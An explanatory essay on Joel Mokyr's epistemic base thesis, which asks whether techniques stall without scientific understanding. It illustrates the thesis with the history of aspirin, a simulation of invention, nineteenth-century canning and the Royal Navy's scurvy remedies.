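# Joel Mokyr's epistemic base thesis: whether techniques stall without scientific understanding

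## What is the epistemic base of a technique?

The epistemic base of a technique is what people know or believe about the natural processes that make it work. The term comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University and Tel Aviv University, who used it in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) to explain why economic growth became lasting after the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr holds that a technique based on little such knowledge tends to stay isolated and soon stops improving. After 1800, he argues, explanations of techniques became more numerous and easier to consult, and invention continued instead of stopping as it had before.

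Income estimates in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) show that Renaissance Italy, Holland in its Golden Age and seventeenth-century Sweden all grew richer for a time, but each expansion faded. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, puts average growth at 0.15 to 0.20 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution, with frequent setbacks, and at 1.5 percent or more afterwards. Income per head takes roughly 350 to 460 years to double at the earlier rate, but about 47 years at 1.5 percent. Trade and better institutions accounted for most of the early growth, and invention for much less, although medieval Europeans produced the mechanical clock, movable type and spectacles.

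Progress could also have stalled after the inventions that followed 1760. Mokyr imagines a Europe that switched from wool to cotton, from animal power to stationary steam engines and from expensive to cheap wrought iron, and then stayed there, much as it had settled into the inventions of the fifteenth century. Instead, a second run of improvements followed, including Roberts's self-acting spinning mule in 1825, Neilson's hot blast for ironmaking in 1829 and the telegraph in the late 1830s. Growth in British income per head rose to around 1.1 percent a year after 1830. Mokyr finds this continued progress more puzzling than the famous machines of the first decades.

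Mokyr starts with the world before 1750, which he describes as one of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science, mining without geology". Its ironmasters and farmers were often good at their work, but they could seldom say why their methods succeeded. Mokyr admits that the description is provocative, perhaps irresponsible, because there is no obvious way to measure whether people knew "relatively little", and much of his vocabulary is an attempt to provide one.

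### A vocabulary for techniques

A technique is a set of instructions for producing a good or service, like a recipe. It is distinct from the objects it involves. For example, a pianist, a tuner and a mover each apply a different technique to the same artifact, a piano. All techniques together make up prescriptive knowledge, or knowledge of how to do things. Propositional knowledge consists of beliefs about how nature behaves. Astronomers added to propositional knowledge when they discovered Neptune, which already existed. The invention of the diesel engine created something new, and so added to prescriptive knowledge. Mokyr calls the two kinds together useful knowledge. A society's useful knowledge includes everything at least one member knows, plus whatever people have stored in books, drawings and objects and can still retrieve.

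The early history of aspirin illustrates these terms. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported to the Royal Society that powdered willow bark cured fevers. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood 2015) describes his procedure. Stone dried a pound of bark beside a baker's oven for three months, then pounded and sifted it. He tried 20 grains on his own fever, raised the dose when he felt no ill effects, and gave the powder to about 50 people over five years. Drying, sifting and dosing are steps in a technique, so they belong to prescriptive knowledge. The fact that willow bark relieves fever belongs to propositional knowledge because it is a fact about nature.

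The epistemic base of Stone's remedy contained little more than that fact. Mokyr calls a technique a singleton technique if nobody knows anything about it except that it works, because its base has a single element. (The fact that a technique works counts as propositional knowledge, so no base is ever empty.) Another of his examples, mentioned in Robert Atkinson's review *The New Knowledge Economy* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccination of 1796.

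Every technique also has a minimum epistemic base, the least that a society must know before anyone can invent it. The minimum for willow powder was tiny, since a curious person with a fever could stumble on it. Mokyr contrasts such finds with magnetic resonance imaging, which people ignorant of the physics could not have invented by luck. The actual base can exceed the minimum by any amount, because there is always more to learn about why something works. A society that meets the minimum may still not invent the technique. The wheelbarrow was feasible long before it appeared, but presumably nobody had thought of it.

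Carrying out instructions takes a different kind of knowledge from writing them. Mokyr calls the knowledge needed to carry them out competence, and compares the two to playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata and composing it. Some competence is never written down, so an apothecary following Stone's account would still have had to judge when the bark was dry enough and the powder fine enough.

Access cost is the time, effort and money a person needs to find out whether a piece of knowledge exists and where, acquire it, and check that it is correct. Hippocrates had known of the willow bark remedy in the fourth century BC, but when Stone searched for earlier uses of the bark, he found only references to the tree's name, according to Wood. Stone published his own findings, but people can also raise access costs deliberately by keeping knowledge secret. In 1679 the English physician Robert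 Talbor cured the son of Louis XIV of malaria with a private potion, and received 2,000 gold crowns and a pension on terms that kept the recipe hidden until his death. The potion turned out to be cinchona bark, the source of quinine, with rose leaves, lemon juice and wine.

*Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* (Mokyr 2002) defines tightness, the last of these terms, by confidence and consensus. Knowledge is tight when people hold it firmly and few hold conflicting views. Techniques whose results are easy to see become tight without help from theory. For example, anyone can compare a laser printer with a dot-matrix printer. When results are hard to observe, people rely more on the explanation, so a technique that rests on a doubtful explanation remains doubtful too.

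### How the base under aspirin widened

Chemists were the first to widen the epistemic base of the willow bark remedy. Johann Andreas Buchner isolated the bark's active ingredient in 1827, and Charles Gerhardt synthesised a form of acetylsalicylic acid in 1853. In 1897 chemists at the German company Bayer made the compound in a stable, pure form, which the company sold as aspirin. By then chemists knew the structure of the molecule but not how it acted in the body.

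Mokyr separates macroinventions, which are radically new techniques, from microinventions, the small improvements that later refine and adapt them. The line between the two is seldom sharp, but aspirin looks more like a microinvention. Bayer developed it as a rival to sodium salicylate, which was already used to treat arthritis but irritated the stomach. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* therefore describes aspirin as probably the first "me-too" drug. If this history contains a macroinvention, it is the much older step of using willow to treat fever and pain.

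Aspirin's mechanism remained uncertain until 1971. Wood recounts how John Vane's team at the Wellcome Foundation in Beckenham showed that year that aspirin and similar drugs block cyclooxygenases (COX), the enzymes that start the production of prostaglandins and related molecules, which regulate inflammation, pain and clotting. Vane shared the 1982 Nobel Prize in medicine for this line of work.

One consequence was a new use for aspirin at low doses. Blood platelets make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while the cells lining blood vessels make prostacyclin, which opposes it. Platelets have no nuclei, so they cannot replace a COX enzyme once aspirin has disabled it, whereas the lining cells can. A low dose therefore suppresses thromboxane for the life of the platelet but barely affects prostacyclin. *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia* traces the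 rationale for low-dose treatment to these discoveries of the 1970s, and by the 1980s doctors were using it to prevent repeat heart attacks. The treatment was a microinvention because it mainly changed the dose and purpose of an existing drug.

Aspirin also shows why tightness matters. Researchers had noticed its effect on platelets in the late 1960s, but *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* reports that the tests used at the time made it look like a weak agent that caused only a minor defect in clotting. Patients can't see the heart attacks that a daily tablet prevents, so confidence in such a treatment has to come from statistics and from an account of how it works.

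Vane's discovery also made possible a family of drugs that nobody could have found in Stone's way. Biochemists learned that there are two main COX enzymes: COX-1, which is present in the stomach lining, and COX-2, which inflamed tissue produces. The COX-2 molecule has a large cleft at one position, and chemists designed drugs to fit it, hoping to relieve pain without the stomach bleeding that aspirin can cause. The minimum base of these drugs was therefore far larger than a singleton. The drugs spared the stomach, but they also cut prostacyclin while leaving thromboxane alone. Heart attacks and strokes increased, and most of the drugs came off the market. The wide base had let chemists target a particular enzyme, but not predict all the effects of doing so.

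Aspirin does not fit a crude version of Mokyr's thesis, in which a technique stands still until someone explains it. Phenylbutazone arrived in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s, all before Vane explained how aspirin works. Their developers used aspirin as a model and looked for other compounds with the same profile of effects. Organic chemistry gave them a wide base for making and altering molecules, but the base for understanding what those molecules did in the body was still narrow. Calling a technique's base "wide" or "narrow" without saying which part is meant can hide this difference.

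### What the idea does not require

Mokyr's category of propositional knowledge is much wider than science. It includes the direction of the trade winds, the lubricating qualities of oil, the response of crops to fertilizer and the breeder's observation that offspring tend to share their parents' conspicuous traits, as well as geography and catalogues of working techniques. A workshop with no scientist in it may therefore have a respectable epistemic base, and we can infer little about how wide an inventor's base was from evidence that the inventor had never read Newton.

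The base doesn't have to be true, either. For centuries physicians treated patients on the theory that disease came from an imbalance of bodily fluids, or humours. Eighteenth-century metallurgists, among them René Réaumur and Torbern Bergman, worked with phlogiston, a substance that burning was thought to release. People drained swamps because they thought "bad air" caused malaria, and draining them was sensible even though the theory was wrong. Stone's willow bark powder was also useful, although his reasoning was wrong. He noticed the bark because it tasted as bitter as cinchona bark, and because willows grow in damp places, where agues were common and where, by a maxim of the time, the cure ought to grow too. But the quinine in cinchona kills the malaria parasite, while the salicylates in willow act on the body's own chemistry. A few of Stone's patients recovered only partially until he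 mixed in some cinchona, which suggests to Wood that they had malaria.

This raises a difficulty about what "wide" means. Humoral medicine had an elaborate doctrine behind it, so anyone who counted beliefs would have to call its base wide. Mokyr instead ranks one base above another if the techniques resting on it perform better by some agreed criterion. This is reasonable but risks circularity. If a good base is identified by good performance, then saying that good bases lead to good performance explains nothing. To test the thesis, a historian needs evidence of what people knew that doesn't depend on how well their techniques worked.

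People can use a technique without knowing its epistemic base. In Mokyr's example of aspirin, neither the doctor nor the patient has to study prostaglandins, though a scientist trying to design a painkiller with fewer side effects may have to. Even an inventor doesn't need to know the whole base, provided that someone knows the rest and the inventor can reach that person or their writings. This is why access cost matters so much in the theory. Learning the Schrödinger equation would take most people years, but an advanced student of quantum mechanics can look it up in a minute. The access cost that matters to a society is the one its best-placed expert faces.

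### Where the idea came from

*The Gifts of Athena* set out the theory in full. Mokyr's conference paper of the same year reduced it to numbered definitions, and his 2005 chapter in the *Handbook of Economic Growth* added ten general statements about how the two kinds of knowledge relate. The distinction between macroinventions and microinventions dates back to his work of 1990.

Mokyr acknowledges that his framework builds on earlier work. His division of useful knowledge resembles the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. He also draws on Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed that a proposition can be right or wrong while an action can only succeed or fail. Polanyi pointed out that patent law reflects this difference by protecting inventions but not discoveries. The phrase "useful knowledge" comes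 from the economist Simon Kuznets. Kuznets seems to have preferred "tested knowledge", but Mokyr avoids that term because people disagree about what counts as an acceptable test. In choosing the technique as his basic unit, Mokyr follows the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who had described production in terms of routines. He added the idea that the width of a technique's base varies through history and affects how far the technique can develop.

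Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Nobel Prize, *From stagnation to sustained growth*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of growth in which new products drive out old ones. Mokyr's prerequisites go beyond the epistemic base. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists the joint evolution of science and technology, a supply of skilled mechanics and a society willing to accept disruption. In a 2004 review, Atkinson had made the related complaint that a theory centred on knowledge does not explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when France arguably had the deeper science. In his handbook chapter, Mokyr largely accepts the point. He credits Britain's lead to adaptable institutions, competent workmen and peace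 at home, and uses the growth of knowledge only to explain why western Europe as a whole kept advancing.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) called AI "a fabulous RA", or research assistant. A superhuman mind, a hypothetical AI that reasons far better than any human in every field, might be much more than that. The thesis also raises the question of whether such a mind could supply a technique's missing base by reasoning alone, or would have to build one through experiments as Vane's team did.

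## Why would a technique that nobody understands stop improving?

People who do not know why a technique works can improve it only by changing something and seeing what happens. In Mokyr's account this pays for a while and then stops paying, because they use up the easy changes and have little idea where to look for others. The argument rests on the ten general statements in his 2005 handbook chapter. Six of them set out the ideas of a minimum base and of tightness, and add that a base can be false, that few people need to know it, and that meeting the minimum does not guarantee an invention. The other four are about progress. In shortened form, Mokyr holds that:

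- While the base under a technique stays the same, it restrains improvement, though widening it also brings diminishing returns in the end.
- The wider the base relative to the minimum, the likelier an invention becomes.
- The wider the base, the likelier people are to improve, adapt and refine a technique they already have.
- The base is usually narrow when a technique first appears. In the last two centuries it has often widened afterwards, sometimes because of the invention itself.

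The thesis mixes three separate claims about progress: a wider epistemic base makes invention more likely, makes improvement easier, and keeps improvement going. One can accept the first two and doubt the third. Suppose there are only fifty ways to improve some technique. Knowledge that makes them easier to find will bring the technique to its limit sooner. Improvement continues past that limit only if new knowledge adds to the fifty. Mokyr needs the third claim most, since he wants to explain why invention did not peter out after 1800.

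### How understanding makes search cheaper

The simplest saving comes from avoiding blind alleys. Alchemy, the attempt to turn base metals into gold, occupied some of the best minds of the scientific revolution, Isaac Newton's above all. By 1780 it was in sharp decline, and Mokyr notes that nineteenth-century chemists knew enough to see that the search was a waste of talent. Their knowledge produced no gold, but it freed capable people for problems they could solve. (His companion example, astrology, is less convincing. He puts its survival down to a narrow base, but astronomers have long known enough to reject it.)

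Understanding also helps people tune a technique. Most techniques have settings, such as a temperature, a dose or the proportions of a mixture. Someone who knows what each setting does can adjust it on purpose and trace a fault to its cause. For example, the rationale for low-dose aspirin treatment came from learning how the drug acts on platelets.

Moving a technique to a new material or a new use is harder without an explanation, because a rule learned by trial may hold only under the conditions of the trial. The economist Richard Nelson illustrates this with an invented puzzle in *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning*. A searcher must choose among 36 paths using only the marks at their entrances. The average payoff is 1. Six paths are marked with one to six asterisks, a different number for each, and each pays as much as its number of asterisks. The rest pay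 0 or 1. Some paths also carry an X, which is unrelated to the payoff, but by chance one group of X paths pays 3.67 on average, slightly more than the 3.5 average for paths with asterisks.

A searcher who believes in the X will therefore do well, but for the wrong reason. Only a searcher who notices the asterisks can count them and take the path that yields 6 every time. Reshuffling the marks would make the belief in the X worthless, but the rule about asterisks would still hold. Nelson sees the "bad air" theory of disease as a real case. It worked when foul smells accompanied the true causes, but people could not use it to identify the carrier of a particular disease.

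Inventors also improve one technique by borrowing from another. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give the Wright brothers as an example. The brothers saw that a flying machine, like a bicycle, needs a rider who constantly controls it, a problem many of their rivals had not identified. They studied how birds use their wing tips to roll, and twisted a cardboard box to show how an aeroplane's wings could warp to make it roll too.

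Borrowing of this kind depends at least as much on how easily people can access existing knowledge as on the width of the base. A person can sometimes copy a trick from another trade without knowing why it works, so a good catalogue of unexplained techniques would help. Mokyr (2007) argues in *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* that artisans were poorly placed to borrow because borrowing meant taking tricks from activities unrelated to their own.

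### A worked example

How many trials understanding saves depends on how the parts of a technique interact. In a made-up example, a potter who wants stronger pots can vary six settings: clay type, sand content, drying time, kiln temperature, firing time and glaze. Each setting has five levels, so there are 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, recipes. At one firing a day, testing them all would take almost 43 years. If the potter learns from a theory of ceramics that only sand content and kiln temperature affect strength, just 5<sup>2</sup>, or 25, recipes remain, and testing them takes less than four weeks.

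That comparison overstates the value of the theory, because a potter without it doesn't have to test every recipe. The potter could start from the usual recipe and change one setting at a time, trying the four other levels of each. This takes 1 + (6 × 4) = 25 firings, the same number the potter with the theory needed. If the best level of each setting doesn't depend on the levels of the others, combining the six best levels gives the best of all the recipes. A potter who had the theory and also changed one setting at a time would need only 9 firings, so the theory would save 16 firings instead of 15,600.

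Now suppose that the settings do interact. A hotter kiln cracks the pot unless the clay contains extra sand, and extra sand weakens the pot at the usual temperature, but the two changes together make it stronger. A potter who changes one setting at a time will conclude that the usual recipe is the best one and give up. There are 240 ways to change two settings at once and 1,280 ways to change three, so a blind search soon takes many trials. A potter who knew why pots crack would change the sand and the temperature together.

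Some evidence from patents is consistent with this explanation. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search for useful combinations of components. They argue that science leads inventors to good combinations more directly, eliminates fruitless lines of research and encourages them to persist after failures, and that it helps most when the components are tightly coupled. Their analysis of patent data supports this. However, the evidence mainly concerns how hard it is to find new combinations, because patent counts do not show whether any one technique kept improving.

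Interaction between components also slows improvement by trial and error. Basnet and Magee adopt a model by James McNerney and colleagues in which each attempt changes one component of a product, which can affect others, and the makers keep the change only if the whole product gets cheaper. If each component affects *d* components, including itself, then after many attempts (*m*) the cost falls roughly in proportion to *m*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. To halve the cost, the makers must double the total number of attempts if each component affects only itself, but multiply it by eight if each affects three. The makers in this model don't understand the product, and improvement slows a great deal but never quite stops.

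### Why returns fall while the base stays the same

Mokyr explains why tinkering yields less over time by comparing the epistemic base to a fixed factor of production, an input that stays the same while others grow. Farmland is the usual example. Ten workers on a field grow more than five do, but not twice as much, because they share the same land, and at some point another worker adds almost nothing. In Mokyr's comparison, the base is like the land and tinkerers' effort is like the workers. Extra effort improves the technique less and less, and there may even be a limit to how far it can improve.

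Suppose people try to improve a technique by drawing variations at random from a fixed stock and keeping the best one so far. The tenth variation has a one in ten chance of beating the previous nine, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance of beating the previous 99. On average, the first 100 trials produce about five successive records, counting the first trial, and the next 900 produce only about two more. Improvement can therefore slow even when people work as hard and as cleverly as before, because the standard they have to beat rises while the stock of variations stays the same.

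The economist John Muth used the same principle in 1986 to explain why the cost of making a product falls as a factory gains experience. According to Basnet and Magee, Muth showed that random search among fixed possibilities yields fewer and fewer improvements, and argued that the figures for fixed designs eventually stop improving. This only partly supports Mokyr, because the workers in such factories were refining a single design, which has limits whether or not anyone understands it.

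A wider epistemic base can help people in this position find the better variations among those they can already try, or it can add variations that were out of reach before. If it only helps them search, they find the best available variation sooner and then stop improving the technique. The COX-2 painkillers are an example of a variation that a wider base added.

So improvement continues only if the epistemic base keeps widening. In a 2003 draft of the handbook chapter, Mokyr wrote that bases often widen after an invention appears. The published version limits this claim to the last two centuries. This small change matters because if bases had always widened this way, the thesis could not explain why so many earlier inventions led to so little.

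### A formal version of the argument

Basnet and Magee, two researchers at MIT, built a simulation around Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge. It begins with a few basic ideas, each of which uses some natural effect for the first time, such as a fibre that carries light by reflecting it internally. At each step, inventors pair up the ideas in the pool, and each pair has a 25 percent chance of yielding a new idea, which joins the pool. Since there are half as many pairs as ideas, the pool grows indefinitely by 12.5 percent a step, or at a continuous rate of 0.118.

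Basnet and Magee thought endless growth was unrealistic because it required inventors to combine the same few ideas over and over. They therefore allowed each new idea to use a given basic idea only once. With *n* basic ideas, there are then 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible ideas, one for each selection of basic ideas. Five basic ideas allow 31, and twenty allow 1,048,575. The number of ideas grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and stops growing when inventors have made every combination.

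New understanding raises this ceiling. Scientific knowledge grows separately in the simulation, and each time its explanatory power has multiplied by a set ratio, inventors gain one new basic idea. The results depend on how many basic ideas there are to begin with and how quickly new ones arrive:

| Basic ideas at the start | Growth in understanding needed for each new basic idea | Growth rate of the pool |
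|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 0.123 |
| 5 | 3-fold | 0.055 |
| 5 | 5-fold | 0.039 |
| 10 | 5-fold | 0.117 |
| 20 | 5-fold | 0.119 |

With few basic ideas and slow science, the pool grows in spurts separated by long halts, and its overall growth rate falls to between a third and a half of the unrestricted rate. The pool takes about six steps to double, and each new basic idea roughly doubles its ceiling. Once the pool is close to its ceiling, a new basic idea therefore has to arrive about every six steps to avoid a halt.

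A large initial stock of basic ideas can hide the problem for a long time. In these runs, where one step stands for a year, inventors working at the unrestricted rate would exhaust five basic ideas in about 15 years, ten in about 39 and twenty in about 92. Technology could therefore advance steadily for most of a century with no new understanding and then stop, and an observer halfway through would see no sign that it was going to stop.

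The simulation shows that Mokyr's argument is coherent, but it is not independent evidence for it. Basnet and Magee wrote the need for understanding into the rules, so their simulated inventors could not get past a ceiling without it. They left out accidental finds like Edward Stone's willow bark, in which someone uses a natural effect before anyone understands it, although they accept that this often happens. They also made every idea immediately available to everyone, which sets Mokyr's access cost at zero. Their ceiling applies to a society's whole pool of ideas, not to one technique at a time, as Mokyr's fixed factor does. They acknowledge that nobody can independently measure how many basic ideas a society started with.

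### What the thesis does not claim

Mokyr does not claim that science must come first. He accepts that artisans such as Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, and the clockmaker John Harrison can make considerable progress through a series of small improvements. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, points out that only a minority of new technologies rely directly on science. In his reading of the patent research, science helps inventors most when they are trying something unfamiliar.

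Knowledge does not guarantee invention. The Romans knew about glass and optics but never invented eyeglasses. Mokyr thinks this was partly because the people who made things communicated poorly with the people who knew the relevant theory. In his 2002 conference paper, he compares a society's propositional knowledge to an animal's genes. A giraffe's genes prevent it from looking like a hippopotamus, but they do not determine everything about it. Likewise, a society needs advanced physics to build a nuclear reactor, but it may have the physics and choose not to build one.

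A wider epistemic base does not always help much, either. Mokyr expects that learning more about a given technique will eventually improve it less and less. Even a large benefit may take a long time to arrive. Electricity fascinated eighteenth-century experimenters, but according to Mokyr their work did little for the economy before the telegraph of the late 1830s, apart from Franklin's lightning rod. Nelson adds that a general theory often indicates good practice only broadly. The germ theory of disease was a great advance, but people still had to discover that cholera spreads through water and malaria through mosquitoes before they could fight either disease effectively.

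### What would count against it?

The clearest counterexample would be a technique that kept improving for generations and spread to new materials and uses, while people's knowledge of why it worked did not grow. It would also be hard to maintain that understanding makes improvement easier if a comparison of many techniques showed that they advanced no faster after people learned to explain them than similar techniques that remained unexplained.

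A stalled technique is weaker evidence for Mokyr's thesis than it may seem because, as Nelson argues, the cause may instead be that people cannot see or control what they are doing. Navigators knew why longitude mattered long before they could measure it at sea, and they needed an accurate clock, the chronometer, more than a new theory. Doctors who treat early breast or prostate cancer may have to wait many years to learn whether a treatment prevents early deaths. Progress in such fields can be slow even when people understand the underlying science well.

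Mokyr defines propositional knowledge so broadly that counterexamples to his thesis are harder to find than they should be. The definition includes what artisans know and, in the extreme case, personal experience of the form "I tried it and it works, but I don't know how". A potter who finds that more sand makes a better pot has learned a fact about nature, and so has widened the base. If every successful improvement widens the base in this way, no technique could ever improve while its base stayed the same, and the thesis would be true only by definition.

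The vague timing also makes the thesis hard to test. Mokyr expects techniques with narrow bases to reach stasis "fairly soon", and a society with only artisanal knowledge to return to a technological equilibrium "eventually". A defender can always reply that a technique that is still improving has not reached its limit, and the simulated runs above show that the limit may be many decades away.

These problems become manageable if the base includes only knowledge that extends beyond the cases people have already tried. A record that more sand made one pot stronger would not qualify, but the explanation that sand reduces cracking because it shrinks less than clay would, since it also applies to pots nobody has made yet. A historian can then check letters, manuals and drawings from before a change to see whether people could predict its effect. This would also avoid judging a base by the performance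 of the technique that rests on it.

One of Mokyr's predictions comes close to this standard. He argues that a society of artisans will stop advancing unless outsiders keep supplying it with new knowledge, and a historian can usually identify outsiders without asking how well a technique performed. He cites South and East Asia, where highly skilled artisans worked in societies that historians associate with technological stasis, though those societies also differed from Europe in many other ways. His other example, France, is awkward for him because it had plenty of skilled artisans and some of the best scientists in Europe, yet for decades could not match British steam engines and ironworking.

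## What happened to canning, scurvy cures and waterwheels?

Canners, naval surgeons and millwrights relied on techniques that worked long before anyone could explain them. Canning is one of Mokyr's own examples. Scurvy and waterwheels make useful comparisons, because the navy's cure for scurvy grew weaker while nobody knew why it worked, and waterwheels improved with help from a wrong theory. In each case someone changed part of the technique, such as the size of a tin or the fruit in a ration, so we can ask how well people foresaw the result.

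### Canning before bacteriology

Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner and distiller, began his experiments in 1795. He corked food in glass bottles and heated them in a bath of water. The middle of the bottles reached 190 to 200°F, according to *Commercial Canning and How to Use Canned Foods*, an American guide from the early twentieth century. In late 1803 health officers at the naval port of Brest opened bottles that had spent three months at anchor there, and reported that the peas and beans tasted freshly picked.

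The French interior minister awarded Appert 12,000 francs in January 1810. The minister's letter, printed in *The Book For All Households* (1920), the English translation of Appert's manual, required Appert to publish an exact description of his method and hand over 200 copies. In Mokyr's terms, the state was paying to lower the access cost. Peter Durand patented food containers, including tin ones, in England the same year, and by 1814 Bryan Donkin was supplying the Royal Navy with canned soups and meats.

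Appert's translator, K. G. Bitting, remarks that science gave Appert little or no help. Appert thought his bottles kept because he had heated the food enough and then shut out the air. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, the leading chemist of the day, investigated for the French government and reported that food spoils by oxidation. Chemists and canners accepted this until bacteriology replaced it. The theory had some practical value, since food in a leaky tin does go bad. But it led canners to work hard at getting a good vacuum, sometimes venting a tin two or three times.

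Canners who thought the seal preserved the food also had little reason to worry about the size of the tin. Heat takes longer to reach the middle of a big tin, and the Royal Navy liked very large ones, some weighing up to twenty pounds. National Geographic reports that factories often failed to heat them enough, and the result was "masses of putrefaction".

New foods caused similar trouble. Isaac Winslow first tried to can corn in 1839. Most of his batches failed, but enough survived that he kept trying every year, and he had a reasonably dependable method by 1852. Corn needs much more heat than fruit does, but at the time people could learn this only from failed batches.

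Even so, canning improved a great deal in these decades. Most vegetables need temperatures above the boiling point of water, so canners added salt to the bath, and later calcium chloride, which let them heat it to as much as 250°F. *Canning Industry* credits the hotter bath to Isaac Solomon, the manager of a Baltimore tomato cannery, in 1860, while Smith (2004), in *Canning and Bottling*, dates the use of calcium chloride to 1861. Heating time fell from five or six hours to less than one, and a factory could now make about 20,000 cans a day instead of 2,000 or 3,000. American output rose from five million cans to thirty million during the 1860s.

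Calcium chloride corroded the tins and made them unattractive, so canners turned to the retort, a closed vessel in which they heated cans under pressure. After Appert's successor, Raymond Chevallier-Appert, fitted one with a pressure gauge, temperatures varied by no more than half a degree, where before they might have varied by twenty.

Machines also made canned food cheaper, and their inventors didn't need to know what makes food rot. In 1883 a Madame Faure invented a pea-podding machine that let one person do the work of a hundred or more. Ten years later an American version could strip peas from whole plants, so farmers could mow their fields instead of sending in pickers. USDA's *The Canning of Peas* (1909) describes this as having changed the whole industry.

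Canning therefore did not stall in cost, speed or volume. It may have stalled in reliability, because canners were still losing whole batches in the 1890s. But without a series of spoilage figures for the previous seventy years, it is hard to tell whether reliability had stopped improving or was still improving slowly.

### Canning after bacteriology

Louis Pasteur showed in the early 1860s that microorganisms cause food to spoil. Mokyr dates canning's epistemic base to this discovery, and adds that Pasteur came to regard his own method of preserving wine as a new application of Appert's. But no one in the United States applied bacteriology to canning until H. L. Russell of the University of Wisconsin did in 1895, more than thirty years after Pasteur's discovery.

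Part of the delay arose because canners could infer from Pasteur's work that they had to kill the organisms in the food, but not how hot to make a can of peas or for how long. A few minutes of boiling kills most growing bacteria, but some species form spores, dormant cells that can survive hours of boiling. Biologists did not describe these heat-resistant spores until the 1870s, and even then somebody had to find out which ones lived in which food.

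Russell examined spoiled peas, found spore-forming bacteria in them and recommended more heat. Mokyr reports that raising the temperature from 232°F to 242°F cut the share of spoiled cans from 5 percent to 0.07 percent. The complete trial, which Justin, in *Causes of Fermentation in Canned Vegetables*, a student thesis of about 1907, reprints, covered two lots of peas:

| Peas | Process | Temperature | Minutes | Cans | Swollen cans |
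|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in sugar | Usual | 232°F | 26 | 6,175 | 306 (5.0%) |
| Rich in sugar | Experimental | 242°F | 28 | 11,859 | 8 (0.07%) |
| Low in sugar | Usual | 234°F | 17 | 4,607 | 135 (2.9%) |
| Low in sugar | Experimental | 242°F | 30 | 2,520 | 14 (0.6%) |

Mokyr's figures come from the sugar-rich peas, where spoilage fell more than seventyfold. In the other lot it fell about fivefold, but the heating time also nearly doubled, so the extra ten degrees or so cannot explain the whole drop. The improvement is still impressive, but canners had already found most of the necessary heat by trial and error. The factory's usual process ran about twenty degrees above the boiling point of water.

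Bacteriology gave them a much faster way to find the rest. When peas began to swell at a New York factory, the state's agricultural experiment station isolated a rod-shaped bacterium from the bad cans and put it into sterile ones, which all swelled within 24 hours at body temperature. The station's scientists then heated batches of infected cans at 230°F. Five out of six swelled after 20 minutes, all six after 25 and one out of six after 30. None swelled after 35 or 40 minutes, but the peas were rather overcooked. Thirty minutes at 240°F killed the bacterium and usually left the peas in good condition. The batches were tiny, but each produced a result within days, whereas Winslow had spent thirteen years on corn.

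The best evidence for Mokyr's account comes from canned clams. In 1895 William Lyman Underwood, whose grandfather had founded a Boston canning firm, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) why some of the company's cans swelled even after heating. According to MIT News, he came to spend his afternoons in the laboratory with Samuel Prescott, a young biology instructor. Some cans spoiled without swelling, and the trade called lobster that spoiled this way "black lobster". Smithsonian Magazine's *Black Lobster and the Birth of Canning* quotes Underwood's observation that an unsound can gives a dull tone when struck.

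Prescott later recalled, in an unpublished paper quoted by Food Quality & Safety, that the clams contained "the most resistant spore-forming bacteria I have ever encountered". The spores survived 24 hours at 212°F but died within ten minutes at 250°F. A canner who knew only that boiling preserves food would probably have responded to spoilage by boiling the clams longer, which would not have worked. Mokyr expects a wider epistemic base to prevent this kind of fruitless effort.

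Canners had been able to reach 250°F since the early 1860s, when they began using calcium chloride. They adopted the hotter bath to save time and didn't know that some foods might need that temperature to be safe. The discovery at MIT gave them a reason to use the kind of equipment they already had.

The knowledge also applied to other foods. Prescott and Underwood moved on to canned corn, which often went sour, and set up a laboratory in a Maine factory with an incubator heated by candles. One night the cans inside exploded, according to IFT (2009), the professional society of food technologists. The pair announced their results to packers in 1898 and later extended the work to peas and other products. *Commercial Canning and How to Use Canned Foods* contrasts Winslow's long struggle with its own day, when a canner could work out a process for a new product reasonably quickly.

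### A cure that the navy lost

The French government also valued Appert's preserves as a protection against scurvy, which made sailors' gums swell and bleed, reopened old wounds, and killed many on long voyages. By 1810 the Royal Navy had a better remedy in lemon juice, although its doctors could not explain why it worked.

James Lind, a naval surgeon, had tested six remedies aboard HMS *Salisbury* in May 1747. He chose twelve men whose cases were as similar as he could find, kept them in the same part of the ship on the same basic diet, and gave each pair a different treatment:

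- a quart of cider a day
- drops of dilute sulphuric acid
- vinegar
- half a pint of seawater a day
- two oranges and a lemon a day
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients

The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men eating it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The two men given cider improved a little.

Lind's theory made this result less useful than it now looks. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) he blamed the disease largely on damp air, which he thought blocked perspiration and left waste to rot in the body. He therefore saw citrus as one helpful measure among several. Because fresh fruit did not keep at sea, he also recommended a "rob", a syrup made by heating the juice for hours to evaporate most of the water. Heat and air destroy vitamin C, so the syrup was far weaker than the fruit he had tested. A surgeon whose patients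 took it and did not improve might well conclude that lemons did not treat scurvy.

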